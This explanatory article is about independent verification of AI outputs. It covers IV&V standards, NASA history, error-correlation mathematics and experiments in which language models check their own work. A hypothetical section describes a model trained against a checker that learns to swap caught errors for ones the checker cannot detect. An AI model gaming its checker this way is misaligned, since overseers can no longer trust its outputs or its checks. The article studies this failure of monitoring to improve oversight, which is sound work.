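# Independent verification and validation of AI outputs, and why the model that produced them should not be the only check

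## What independent verification and validation means

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) means having someone other than the maker of a piece of work check whether it meets its specification and serves its intended purpose. Engineers developed the practice for military and space software, starting in the early 1970s with the US Army's Safeguard missile-defence system. It now matters for artificial intelligence because large language models (programs that generate text and code after training on very large collections of both) write software, proofs, reports and medical answers faster than people can read them. A language model often checks this work too, sometimes the same model that wrote it.

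A small Java function shows how such a check can go wrong. `StringUtils.equals` should return "true" when two pieces of text contain the same characters. Java can hold text in different kinds of object, such as a String for finished text or a StringBuilder for text that a program is still assembling. Human programmers wrote a version of the function with a bug: it returned "false" when one "abc" was a String and the other a StringBuilder. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, gave this version to a language model and asked for unit tests, which are short programs that run a function on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected one. The model wrote a test that expected "false", so the buggy function passed it.

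Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied cases in which a model writes a program and then the tests for it. The same misreading of the task can end up in both, so that the code passes the tests even though both are wrong.

The producer is the person or system whose output is being checked. The checker is the person, program, model or organisation that judges that output. If one model fills both roles, the check is a same-model check, even when the second run starts from a blank conversation. To find out whether a checker judged correctly, researchers need ground truth, which is the correct answer established by means other than the models under test. For the Java function, they had a repaired version and a set of human-written tests.

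### Verification and validation

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation with two questions, which a UC Irvine course page reproduces. Verification answers the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" In Boehm's formal definitions, verification determines whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation evaluates the finished software for compliance with its requirements.

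That second definition is narrower than the question it accompanies, because software can meet every written requirement even when the requirements are wrong. A later NASA standard, quoted in *IV&V Surveillance*, a chapter of the agency's software handbook, addresses this by calling for evidence that the product "solves the right problem". Validation in this wider sense includes checking whether the specification was right.

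The faulty Java function fails verification. Other code can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose a shop wants to recognise returning customers and asks a model for a function that compares names exactly. The model writes the function correctly, but the shop's system then treats "Ana Silva" and "ana silva" as two people. No test derived from the request would catch this. The specification for an AI output may be only a sentence or two typed into a chat, and the model has to fill in the rest. Konstantinou and colleagues warn that when a task description is ambiguous, the code and the tests may reflect the same misreading.

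### How independence became an engineering discipline

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, defines independence in its standard 1012. IEEE published the current edition in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The 2004 edition names three parameters of independence (IEEE, 2005).

Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in development and who form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. They should use their own test tools, or first test any they share with the developers, because a fault in a shared tool can hide a fault in the product. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation does the checking. It chooses what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control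 the checkers' budget, so they cannot divert the money before the work is done.

Few arrangements have all three in full. The standard describes five forms, from "classical", in which a separate organisation has complete independence, to "embedded", in which the checkers belong to the development organisation, attend the same reviews and have hardly any independence. In "internal" checking, one step above embedded, a company examines its own product, preferably with different staff. IEEE warns that such checkers can overlook an error because they work from "the same assumptions or development environment" that hid it from the developers. The warning is about colleagues in one company, but it also fits a language model reviewing its own code.

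NASA had this problem in the Space Shuttle programme. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the presidential commission on the accident asked the National Research Council to audit NASA's work on risk. The audit panel reported in January 1988 that IBM, the contractor that wrote the Shuttle's flight software, also did the "independent" checking of it, with some further checks by NASA's Johnson Space Center. That May, NASA hired an outside firm, Intermetrics. Four years later the Shuttle office planned to cancel the contract, which cost $3.2 million a year, arguing that the developers' own process had matured.

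A second National Research Council committee opposed the cancellation. In its interim report, reprinted in the Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the committee counted 37 error reports that the outside checkers had written or prompted. Twelve concerned the most severe class of fault, which could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew, and the developers' process had missed several of these. Four involved the interaction between IBM's main software and Rockwell's backup software, where each contractor had reason to look only at its own part. One of the four could have shut down all the main engines.

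These counts show that outsiders found dangerous faults the insiders had missed. They don't show what share of the faults either group found, because nobody knows how many both missed. IBM, Rockwell and one NASA centre disputed the committee's view that the process was inadequate without an outside check. NASA nevertheless set up a permanent IV&V programme in 1993, which it credits to the recommendations of the Council and the Challenger commission. The agency's handbook gives a reason unrelated to competence: developers "cannot be completely objective when reviewing their own work", and adding more people to the team does not fix this.

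Independent checking can be slower and more expensive than internal checking. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* reports that Air Force officials told its committee that findings take longer to arrive the further the checkers are from the developers' daily work. Internal checkers also know the system better at the start. In *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, Arthur and Nance (2000) argue strongly for outside checking, but cite an estimate that it adds 10 to 18 percent to development costs. They also cite an older study in which finding errors early recovered about a quarter of the money spent on checking when it began with the coding, and nearly all of it or more when it began with the requirements.

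### How a check on an AI output can be independent

Unlike a person, who cannot forget on request what they wrote an hour ago, a model in a new session has no access to what it wrote in the old one unless it is given stored notes. For AI, technical independence therefore involves separate choices about the conversation the checker sees, the information it gets, the model it runs on and the evidence it consults.

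A language model generates each word from everything already in the conversation, so a faulty program written earlier becomes part of the input to the review. A fresh context removes that influence because the checker works in a new session and does not see the conversation that produced the output.

A fresh context achieves little, however, if the user pastes the faulty work into it. Konstantinou and colleagues had five models write programs, kept faulty ones whose errors were hard to expose, and asked the models for tests. Tests written in a new session from the task description alone exposed about 25% of the faults. The figure was about 14% when the request came in a continuing conversation, where the faulty program was the model's own earlier answer. When a new session contained the code along with the description, detection fell by some 13 points on average, about as much as in the continuing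 conversation, so seeing the code seems to have caused most of the drop.

Zhao and colleagues also withheld the code. They had the model turn the suspect function into a short description of its intended behaviour, then gave only that description to the test-writing step. For `StringUtils.equals`, the new test expected "true" and exposed the bug. Withholding the code works for tests because a computer compares the expected and actual results afterwards, but someone reviewing a report has to read it.

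A cross-model check uses a different model from the one that produced the output. The second model may come from another developer or from the same model family, a set of related models that usually share data, design or ancestry. SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, recommends a verifier that shares no code, weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or runtime dependencies with the model it checks. This recommendation doesn't cover training data, and two models with different weights may have learned the same mistake from the same text.

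Checks also differ in the evidence they use. A checker that only rereads an answer relies on that answer and its own training, whereas one that runs the program or looks up the cited article gets new evidence. A check is mechanical when its verdict comes from running a fixed procedure, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a source lookup. A mechanical check can still depend on the producer. The computer ran the test of `StringUtils.equals` correctly, but the expected answer was the problem because the model had taken it from the code.

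Managerial and financial independence apply to AI almost unchanged, since both concern which organisation is responsible. A company that reviews its model's outputs with a competitor's model lacks both kinds of independence, because it still picks the outputs, pays for the review and decides what to do about the findings. An outside auditor who pastes those outputs into the producer's own model is independent of the company but relies on its model. Second-line review, familiar in banks, is done inside an organisation by staff who did not build or run the system and do not report to those who did. In an external audit, an outside body examines the system with its own access to evidence and its own power to report. Arthur and Nance repeat an old question about such independence: "Should a meat inspector work for the packing house?"

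### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker is right when it accepts a correct output or rejects a wrong one. Accepting a wrong output is a false acceptance, and rejecting a correct one is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

A single accuracy figure blurs the two. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a checker has a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 5%. It passes 30 wrong answers and 855 correct ones, and its verdict is right 92.5% of the time. A "checker" that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, yet it lets through all 100 errors. What a user of the accepted answers wants to know is how many of those are wrong. If w is the share of wrong outputs before the check, a the false acceptance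 rate and r the false rejection rate, the answer is

w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − r)),

which here comes to 30 out of 885, or 3.4%. The result depends on the producer as well as the checker: the same checker behind a worse producer passes on a larger share of errors.

The test of `StringUtils.equals` would result in both mistakes in turn. The faulty function passes the test, and the function fails it once somebody repairs it. Zhao and colleagues call such a test misguided.

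False acceptance is usually the worse mistake because an accepted output goes into use, and the approval itself gives people a reason to stop looking. A rejected output goes back to somebody, who loses some time and may discover that it was fine. For the Shuttle, the Council's committee compared $3.2 million a year for outside checking with roughly $2 billion for a replacement orbiter.

In a smaller case in February 2026, Moonwell, a lending service that runs on public blockchains, changed the code that supplies it with prices. The new code valued one token, cbETH, at $1.12, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, and the service then liquidated borrowers' holdings at that false price. The loss was $1.78 million (OECD, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, 2026). According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, the change had passed an AI review by GitHub's Copilot, a human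 review and a vote with 99.1% in favour, and the correction then had to go through a five-day voting and delay period while liquidations continued. The change named Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, but Rekt lists other fixes as the model's contributions, so a person may well have written the faulty price setting.

Rejecting a correct output can be worse than missing an error. A checker that removes a correct warning from a medical report may do as much harm as one that lets a wrong reassurance through, and people learn to ignore a checker that raises too many false alarms.

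### The main kinds of checker

| Checker | How it reaches a verdict | What it may still share with the producer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, same conversation | Rereads its own answer | Everything |
| Same model, fresh context | Reads the output without the conversation behind it | Weights and training data |
| Different model | Reads the output, or solves the task again and compares | Training data, and ancestry within a family |
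| Panel of models | Combines several verdicts | Whatever the members have in common |
| Mechanical check | Runs tests, a proof checker or a source lookup | The specification, or expected answers that the producer wrote |
| Human reviewer | Reads, and sometimes tests or investigates | The producer's own account of the work |
| Second-line review | Separate staff examine the system and its outputs | Employer and budget |
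| External audit | An outside body gathers its own evidence | Funding, if the audited company pays |

An organisation can combine several of these, as Moonwell did, and doing so is worthwhile to the extent that the checkers miss different things. In 2005, IEEE largely assumed that they would. An annex to the standard suggests checking reused software against a separately built prototype, and describes the likelihood of similar errors from two independent sources as "small or unlikely". That likelihood has to be measured for two runs of one model, or for two models that learned from much the same text. The measure is error correlation, which is how far two parties tend to be wrong on the same items, beyond what their separate error rates would produce by chance.

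## Theory: why two checks can fail together

Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, a false claim gets past both 1% of the time. If they err on exactly the same claims, it gets past both 10% of the time, and the second checker adds nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between, depending on how correlated their errors are.

### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

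Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this event false agreement and express its rate in terms of three numbers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two checkers' false acceptance rates, the fractions of false claims that each accepts. For each false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first checker accepts it and 0 if not, and define E₂ the same way for the second. The average of E₁ over these claims is p₁. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both checkers accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement.

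The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. False agreement is therefore p₁p₂ plus the covariance of E₁ and E₂. The correlation, ρ (rho), is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Substituting gives

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

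The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. When both rates are 10%, the first term is 1% and the second is ρ times 9%.

| Error correlation ρ | False claims that both accept | Share of one checker's errors that the other catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The two middle values of ρ are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. They used classifiers trained on the models' internal activity rather than the models' written answers.

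At a given correlation, assuming independence underestimates how often two checkers fail together, and by a larger factor the more accurate they are. Two checkers that each accept 1% of false claims would both accept one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. With ρ = 0.26, they both accept about 27 in 10,000.

The rate of false agreement also has limits that hold whatever the correlation. It cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, min(p₁, p₂), because the better checker must accept every false claim that both accept. If the error rates are 10% and 5%, false agreement is 0.5% under independence and can be at most 5%. (The highest possible ρ is then about 0.69, since two checkers with different error rates cannot err on identical sets of claims.) If the two rates add up to more than 1, false agreement must be at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, if two checkers each accept 60%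 of false claims, at least 20% of false claims will get past both, however differently the checkers work.

The usefulness of a second checker depends on its own error rate as well as on how strongly its errors correlate with the first checker's. If the first checker misses 10% of false claims, adding a coin toss as the second check would let 5% through both, even though the coin's errors are uncorrelated with the checker's. A second checker that also misses 10% would let only 4.2% through both, even if the two checkers' misses had a correlation of 0.36.

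The formula also applies when one of the two parties is the producer, since a model that asserts a false claim has in effect accepted it. If a producer and a checker each accept 10% of false claims, with ρ = 0.36, then both accept the same 4.2% of false claims. The checker therefore passes 42% of the producer's errors, although it passes only 10% of false claims in general. A false acceptance rate measured on other errors can thus greatly understate how many of the producer's errors the checker will pass. Gorbett and colleagues had their models judge fixed claims from existing datasets, and they warn that errors may correlate more when a model judges text that another model wrote.

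Measuring ρ directly requires ground truth, because agreement on a false claim looks just like agreement on a true one. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" with "61 is larger than 72", and giving both to each checker. Two checkers that both accept both statements must share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. Suppose they do this on 6 pairs out of 100, and on 4 other pairs they both accept the false statement and reject the true one. False agreement is then 10%, but the contradictions reveal only 6 percentage points of it, because the verdicts on the other 4 pairs look the same as correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts alone cannot guarantee a higher minimum for false agreement than the rate of these shared contradictions. Two checkers that never contradict themselves would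 score zero on this test but could still share many errors.

### Hard inputs make separate work fail together

Two parties can make correlated errors even if they have never shared data, staff or code. The classic explanation comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers tried to make critical programs reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. Duplicating parts had worked for hardware, and they hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would write programs that failed independently.

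Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, showed that this does not follow. They imagine the whole population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, the difficulty θ(x) (theta) is the share of those programs that fail on x. Now draw two programs from the population at random. On any one input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The average over all the inputs that turn up in use is

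P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If the two checks failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the square of the average difficulty. The variance in difficulty is added to that, and it is never negative. It is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a failure probability of 0.01, and 10% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.5. A single version fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.059², or 0.35%, of inputs. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, about seven times as high.

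The extra joint failures occur because both versions tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Only a tenth of the inputs are hard, but 85% of failures happen on them. Once the first version has failed, the input is probably a hard one, and the chance that the second version fails too rises from 5.9% to about 43%. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of two pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, both pumps always fail under some conditions and never fail under the rest, so the second pump is useless.

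The departure from independence can also be slight. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. The size of the departure depends on how widely difficulty varies, so a low failure rate does not imply independent failures.

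In the example with easy and hard inputs, the variance corresponds to an error correlation of 0.39, slightly above the higher of Gorbett and colleagues' two averages. A measured correlation of that size therefore doesn't prove that two models learned the same mistake from the same text, because both may just be more likely to fail on the same hard questions.

The model also applies to two runs of a single language model that answer the same question in separate sessions. Because the language model chooses its words partly at random, the population is the set of answers it might give, and θ(x) is its chance of getting question x wrong. If it is wrong about half the time on hard questions, a second run will often disagree with the first and expose the error. But if it has firmly learned something false, θ is close to 1 on questions that depend on that falsehood, and the second run will almost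 always repeat the mistake because a fresh context does not change θ.

Adding versions reduces failures less than it would if their failures were independent. In an illustration by Eckhardt and Lee, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and the system takes a majority vote. With independent failures, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it takes seventeen. In the example with easy and hard inputs, each version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, so even an enormous panel would fail on half of the hard inputs, or 5% of the total, compared with 5.9% for one version. If most of the population fails on an input, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Researchers who study panels of AI judges express this loss as an effective number of votes, meaning the number of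 independent judges that would do as well.

A stricter rule, which rejects an output if any checker objects, catches more errors. In the same example, five checkers would all miss an error on only about 0.3% of inputs. But the rule also rejects more correct outputs. If each of the five wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, independently of the others, together they reject about 23%.

All these results are averages over a population, so one pair of programs may fail on entirely separate inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee point out, while another pair may fail on the same ones. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add that engineers can rarely estimate θ for a new project, because that would take many separately written versions. They conclude that the level of dependence has to be measured on the actual system. Language models have made this measurement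 easier, since a developer can generate hundreds of versions in an afternoon.

### How different methods can beat independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population, so both find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They let the two versions come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then gives way to a covariance:

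P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose method B in the earlier example also fails on half of its hard inputs and 1% of the rest, but its hard inputs are a different tenth of the total. Each version still fails on 5.9% of inputs, but both fail on only 0.11%, compared with 0.35% under independence and 2.5% when they share the same hard inputs.

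Littlewood and colleagues suspect this result may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity", because nobody building a real system could justify assuming a negative covariance in advance. But they think two methods will always differ somewhat, so versions built by different methods should fail together less often than versions built by the same method, provided the methods are equally reliable on average. If method B is much worse than method A, two versions built with A can be better than one of each. The advantage also depends on how the system combines the results. If the system works whenever at least one version works, using more methods helps, other things being equal. Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule for a two-out-of-three majority, where mixing methods can make the system less reliable.

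For AI outputs, a "method" could be a choice of model, instructions or programming language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) treats these three choices as the replacement for separate human teams and varies them across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Replacing reading with another kind of check is a larger change of method. A language model adding up a long column of figures may make mistakes that a spreadsheet would not, but the spreadsheet can't detect a missing invoice. If a model checks which invoices belong in the column and the spreadsheet adds them up, their hard cases overlap much less than those of two models that both read the finished total.

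### What a check adds: verifier gain

The formulas so far concern errors that get past two parties. Someone deciding whether to add a checker also wants to know how much better the accepted outputs will be. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted outputs minus the producer's accuracy before the check.

A hypothetical producer is right 80% of the time. Two possible checkers, one lenient and one strict, each accept 95% of its correct outputs. The lenient checker also accepts 70% of its wrong outputs, and the strict checker accepts 20%.

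| Per 1,000 outputs | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct outputs accepted | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 140 | 40 |
| Outputs rejected | 100 | 200 |
| Accuracy among accepted outputs | 84.4% | 95% |
| Verifier gain | 4.4 points | 15 points |

Gain is positive whenever the checker accepts correct outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones, and zero when the two rates are equal. It also depends on the producer's error rate. If the producer is 98% accurate, the strict checker gains only 1.6 points, although it cuts the share of wrong outputs from 2% to about 0.4%.

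Lu and colleagues designed the measure for a procedure in which the producer keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. They argue that, with unlimited attempts, the final accuracy approaches the accuracy among accepted outputs. This is exact only if the questions are about equally difficult. Suppose the producer always gets 80% of the questions right and succeeds on the others once in a hundred tries. On a hard question, the strict checker will nearly always accept a wrong answer before the producer gives a right one. Repeated attempts then raise accuracy by less than one point, compared with a gain of about 15 from a single pass through the checker. In practice, the measure still helps in choosing between checkers. Lu and colleagues ran the procedure with 144 pairings of producer and checker, and the predicted gains tracked the actual ones, more closely with up to ten attempts than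 with three.

### When checking is easier than producing

A checker can be more reliable than the producer if checking is easier than producing. Whether checking is easier depends on the task and on what the producer supplies along with the answer. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article on programs that produce evidence for their own results, uses sorting as an example. To check a sorted list, a program must confirm that the entries are in order and that they are the same entries as in the original. The first check takes a single pass through the list. The second takes about as much work as sorting, at least if the result must be certain. But if the sorting program also reports where each entry came from, the second check takes only a single pass too.

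Computer scientists call this extra information a certificate. The checker needn't trust the program that wrote it, because a false certificate fails the check. The checker can also be short enough for someone to prove it correct, and it works for any sorting program because it depends only on the specification. For the same reason, it can verify an output but not validate it. If the specification calls for ascending order but the user wanted descending order, a list in ascending order will still pass.

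For some yes-or-no questions, only one of the two answers is easy to check. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. If a program answers yes, it can supply that choice for the checker to plug in. If it answers no, it has to supply a proof that every choice fails, and nobody knows how to guarantee a short one. Claims about software are similar. A model that reports a bug can include an input that triggers it, and the checker can confirm the bug by running the program once, but no single input can confirm a report that there are no bugs.

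Checking a fact from memory may be no easier than recalling it. Lu and colleagues tested checking on nine sets of tasks and found larger gains for logic puzzles and mathematics problems than for questions that rely on general or specialist knowledge. To judge from memory whether an answer about chemistry is right, a model needs roughly the same knowledge it would need to answer the question. The check then amounts to answering the question again, so whatever makes the question hard for the checker to answer also makes the answer hard for it to check. If the checker looks the fact up in a reliable source, it no longer has to know the answer.

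A clever method can also make a result easier to check than it seems. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut for checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), a task that Lu and colleagues describe as having none. The checker multiplies both the claimed product and the original matrices by a random column of zeros and ones, then compares the results. This takes far fewer steps than multiplying the matrices in the usual way. Each trial exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so ten trials miss it less than once in a thousand.

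Solving a problem again is still a useful check when there are many ways to be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two parties who are both wrong must agree. If a question has four wrong answers and errors spread evenly over them, two wrong parties pick the same one a quarter of the time and disagree the rest of the time. Errors rarely spread so evenly, since a common misconception leads people to the same wrong answer. Eckhardt and Lee counted matching and differing wrong answers as equally bad because they had in mind systems such as flight control, where nobody has time to resolve a disagreement, but someone checking a report usually has that time.

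### A producer that has learned to satisfy its checker

These formulas all treat the error rates and difficulties as fixed. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* criticizes earlier models of software diversity for this, calling them "essentially static". Debugging makes each version more reliable, but it may also make the versions more alike. For example, if engineers repair two programs using the same tests, the faults that remain in both are the ones those tests miss.

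A similar problem arises when a developer trains a model by rewarding the outputs that a checker accepts. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 80 are correct and 20 are wrong, and that the checker accepts all the correct ones. It catches 16 of the errors and misses the other 4, which are of a kind it cannot detect. The user receives 84 accepted outputs, of which 4, or 4.8%, are wrong. Training discourages the 16 errors that the checker catches. Suppose the model learns to get half of these right and replaces the other half with errors that the checker cannot detect. The model is now correct 88 times out of 100, up from 80, but the checker accepts all 100 outputs, so 12% of what the user receives is wrong.

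The checker has not changed in this example, yet its false acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 100%, because that rate depends on which errors the producer makes. A rate measured before the training is a poor guide to how well the checker will perform on later outputs. Adding checkers helps only if some can detect errors that the others miss. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab, which found that averaging evaluators' scores does not remove an error they all share, and that the error cannot be detected from those scores.

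## Experiments in which a model checks its own work

Research on same-model checks grew out of two findings. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models acting as judges recognised and favoured text they had written. Later experiments have qualified both findings. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which models fix a larger share of their wrong answers than they spoil of their right ones, although detecting the errors remains the bottleneck. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference disappeared when the 2024 experiment was repeated with a stricter control. Neither result makes a model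 a reliable checker of its own work, and in two recent experiments models accepted around 70% of their own wrong answers.

### Six models and their answers about medical images

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Three were general models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal) and three specialised in medicine (MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B). Each answered questions from five public datasets of medical images, for instance about the anatomy in a scan or the number of findings. The researchers then froze the answers and had each model judge its own in a fresh context, where it saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". To establish which answers were actually correct, another language model compared each one with the dataset's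 reference answer. A human expert who repeated this comparison for 100 answers agreed on 98.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers and about 81% of their right ones, so acceptance was only weak evidence that an answer was right. In a later part of the study, 41% of the models' initial answers were correct. At these average rates, about 45% of the answers they accepted would be correct, a verifier gain of roughly 3 points.

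A lenient checker accepts many wrong answers, no matter which model wrote them. To test whether the models were especially lenient with their own answers, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge every one, without revealing which model had written it. They then adjusted statistically for each checker's general leniency and for how readily checkers accept each model's errors. After this adjustment, a checker's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher for its own answers than for other models' answers, depending on the checker.

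Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these figures are not multiples of the acceptance rate. If a checker accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means it accepts 93%.

False acceptances do more damage when the model uses the verdict to revise its answer. Jin and colleagues also ran a loop in which a model answered a question, judged its answer in a fresh context, received the verdict and explanation, and answered again. After five rounds, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but accepted by the model. Only 1.5% to 5.9% had become right. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

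These were small open-weight models, far weaker than the best current systems. Medical images also seem unusually hard to check. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on a sample of medical images than on general ones. The 71% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a leading model would review its own code or report. All six models were more lenient towards their own errors, so this is less likely to be a quirk of one of them, but the experiment cannot show whether it persists in much larger models.

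### Frontier models grading their own mathematics

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested three of the strongest models of the time: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, most of which had no short final answer to look up. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked 780 steps as wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake or built on an earlier one. The models then marked the same steps, including their own.

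The results differed by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. It also accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's. GPT-5, the best checker overall, did not have the same trouble with its own errors, but it also caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own or Claude Sonnet 4's. Some of Gemini's difficulty may therefore arise because its mistakes are hard to spot, an effect that the adjustment by Jin and colleagues is meant to remove. Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps correct regardless of which model wrote them, although only 4 of its own 72 solutions were free of errors.

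All three models were right more often when judging their own steps than when solving them. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but the comparison is an easy test to pass. A checker that approved every step would get the same score as the solver, so it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones to do better.

GPT-5 passed that bar comfortably, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% across all the solutions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so a coin toss would score 50%. For the six models that judged medical images, the corresponding figure was about 55%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the weaker of the 29 checkers that Pandit and colleagues tested approved nearly every step, erring in the same direction as the medical models.

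### Leniency towards any answer

A model that passes its own errors may be lenient towards every answer, or it may prefer the kind of text that it writes itself. Another possibility is that whatever caused the original mistake, such as a misread image or a fact it learned wrongly, still affects it when it checks. Stricter instructions may reduce leniency, and another model may not share the producer's preferences, but a checker that repeats the mistake needs evidence that the producer did not use.

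Leniency is the easiest of these to demonstrate. Jin and colleagues showed Phi-4-Multimodal 68 pairs of opposite answers to yes-or-no questions, one answer at a time. It accepted both "yes" and "no" in 63 of the pairs.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found a similar tendency to accept its own answers in Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from Google. The model answered about 7,200 trivia questions and then judged its answers, accepting 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. The check still had some value, because about 82% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 75.5% of all its answers.

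| Experiment | Material | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues, six models | Medical images | 71% | 19% |
| Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Trivia | 68% | 2% |
| Samanta and colleagues, eight models | Mathematics, science and common sense | 24% | 25% |

The figures from Samanta and colleagues include repeated checks over several rounds of correction. Their models accepted far fewer wrong answers but rejected a quarter of the right ones. Jin and colleagues showed on one dataset that greater strictness alone does not make a better checker. When they changed some of the models' acceptances to rejections at random, false acceptance fell from 72% to 66%, but false rejection rose from 15% to 23%, and balanced accuracy fell.

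Models can also be more lenient when they check work in the conversation that produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for faults in real software and rate how correct the fixes were. The models rated their own faulty fixes more highly in the original conversation than in a fresh context, while their ratings of working fixes changed less, so the ratings were worse at distinguishing good code from bad. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the code had little effect.

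Starting a new session easily fixes that problem, but not others. Jin and colleagues used a fresh context for every verdict and still measured a false acceptance rate of 71%. General leniency cannot explain all of their results, because they adjusted for it before comparing a model's own errors with those of other models.

### Do models prefer their own text?

A model acting as judge may have good reason to prefer its own answers, since a strong model often does write the better one. If a model wins 90% of the comparisons it judges, we can't tell from that figure alone whether it is biased or its answers are good. Researchers have tried to separate bias from quality in several ways.

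One way to measure self-preference is to use an outside estimate of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) introduced a score that compares a judge's marks for its own responses with "gold" judgments, which stand in for the true quality, and counts only the difference as self-preference. The method depends on the gold judgments being sound, but these came from a panel of three other language models, which may have shared preferences of their own.

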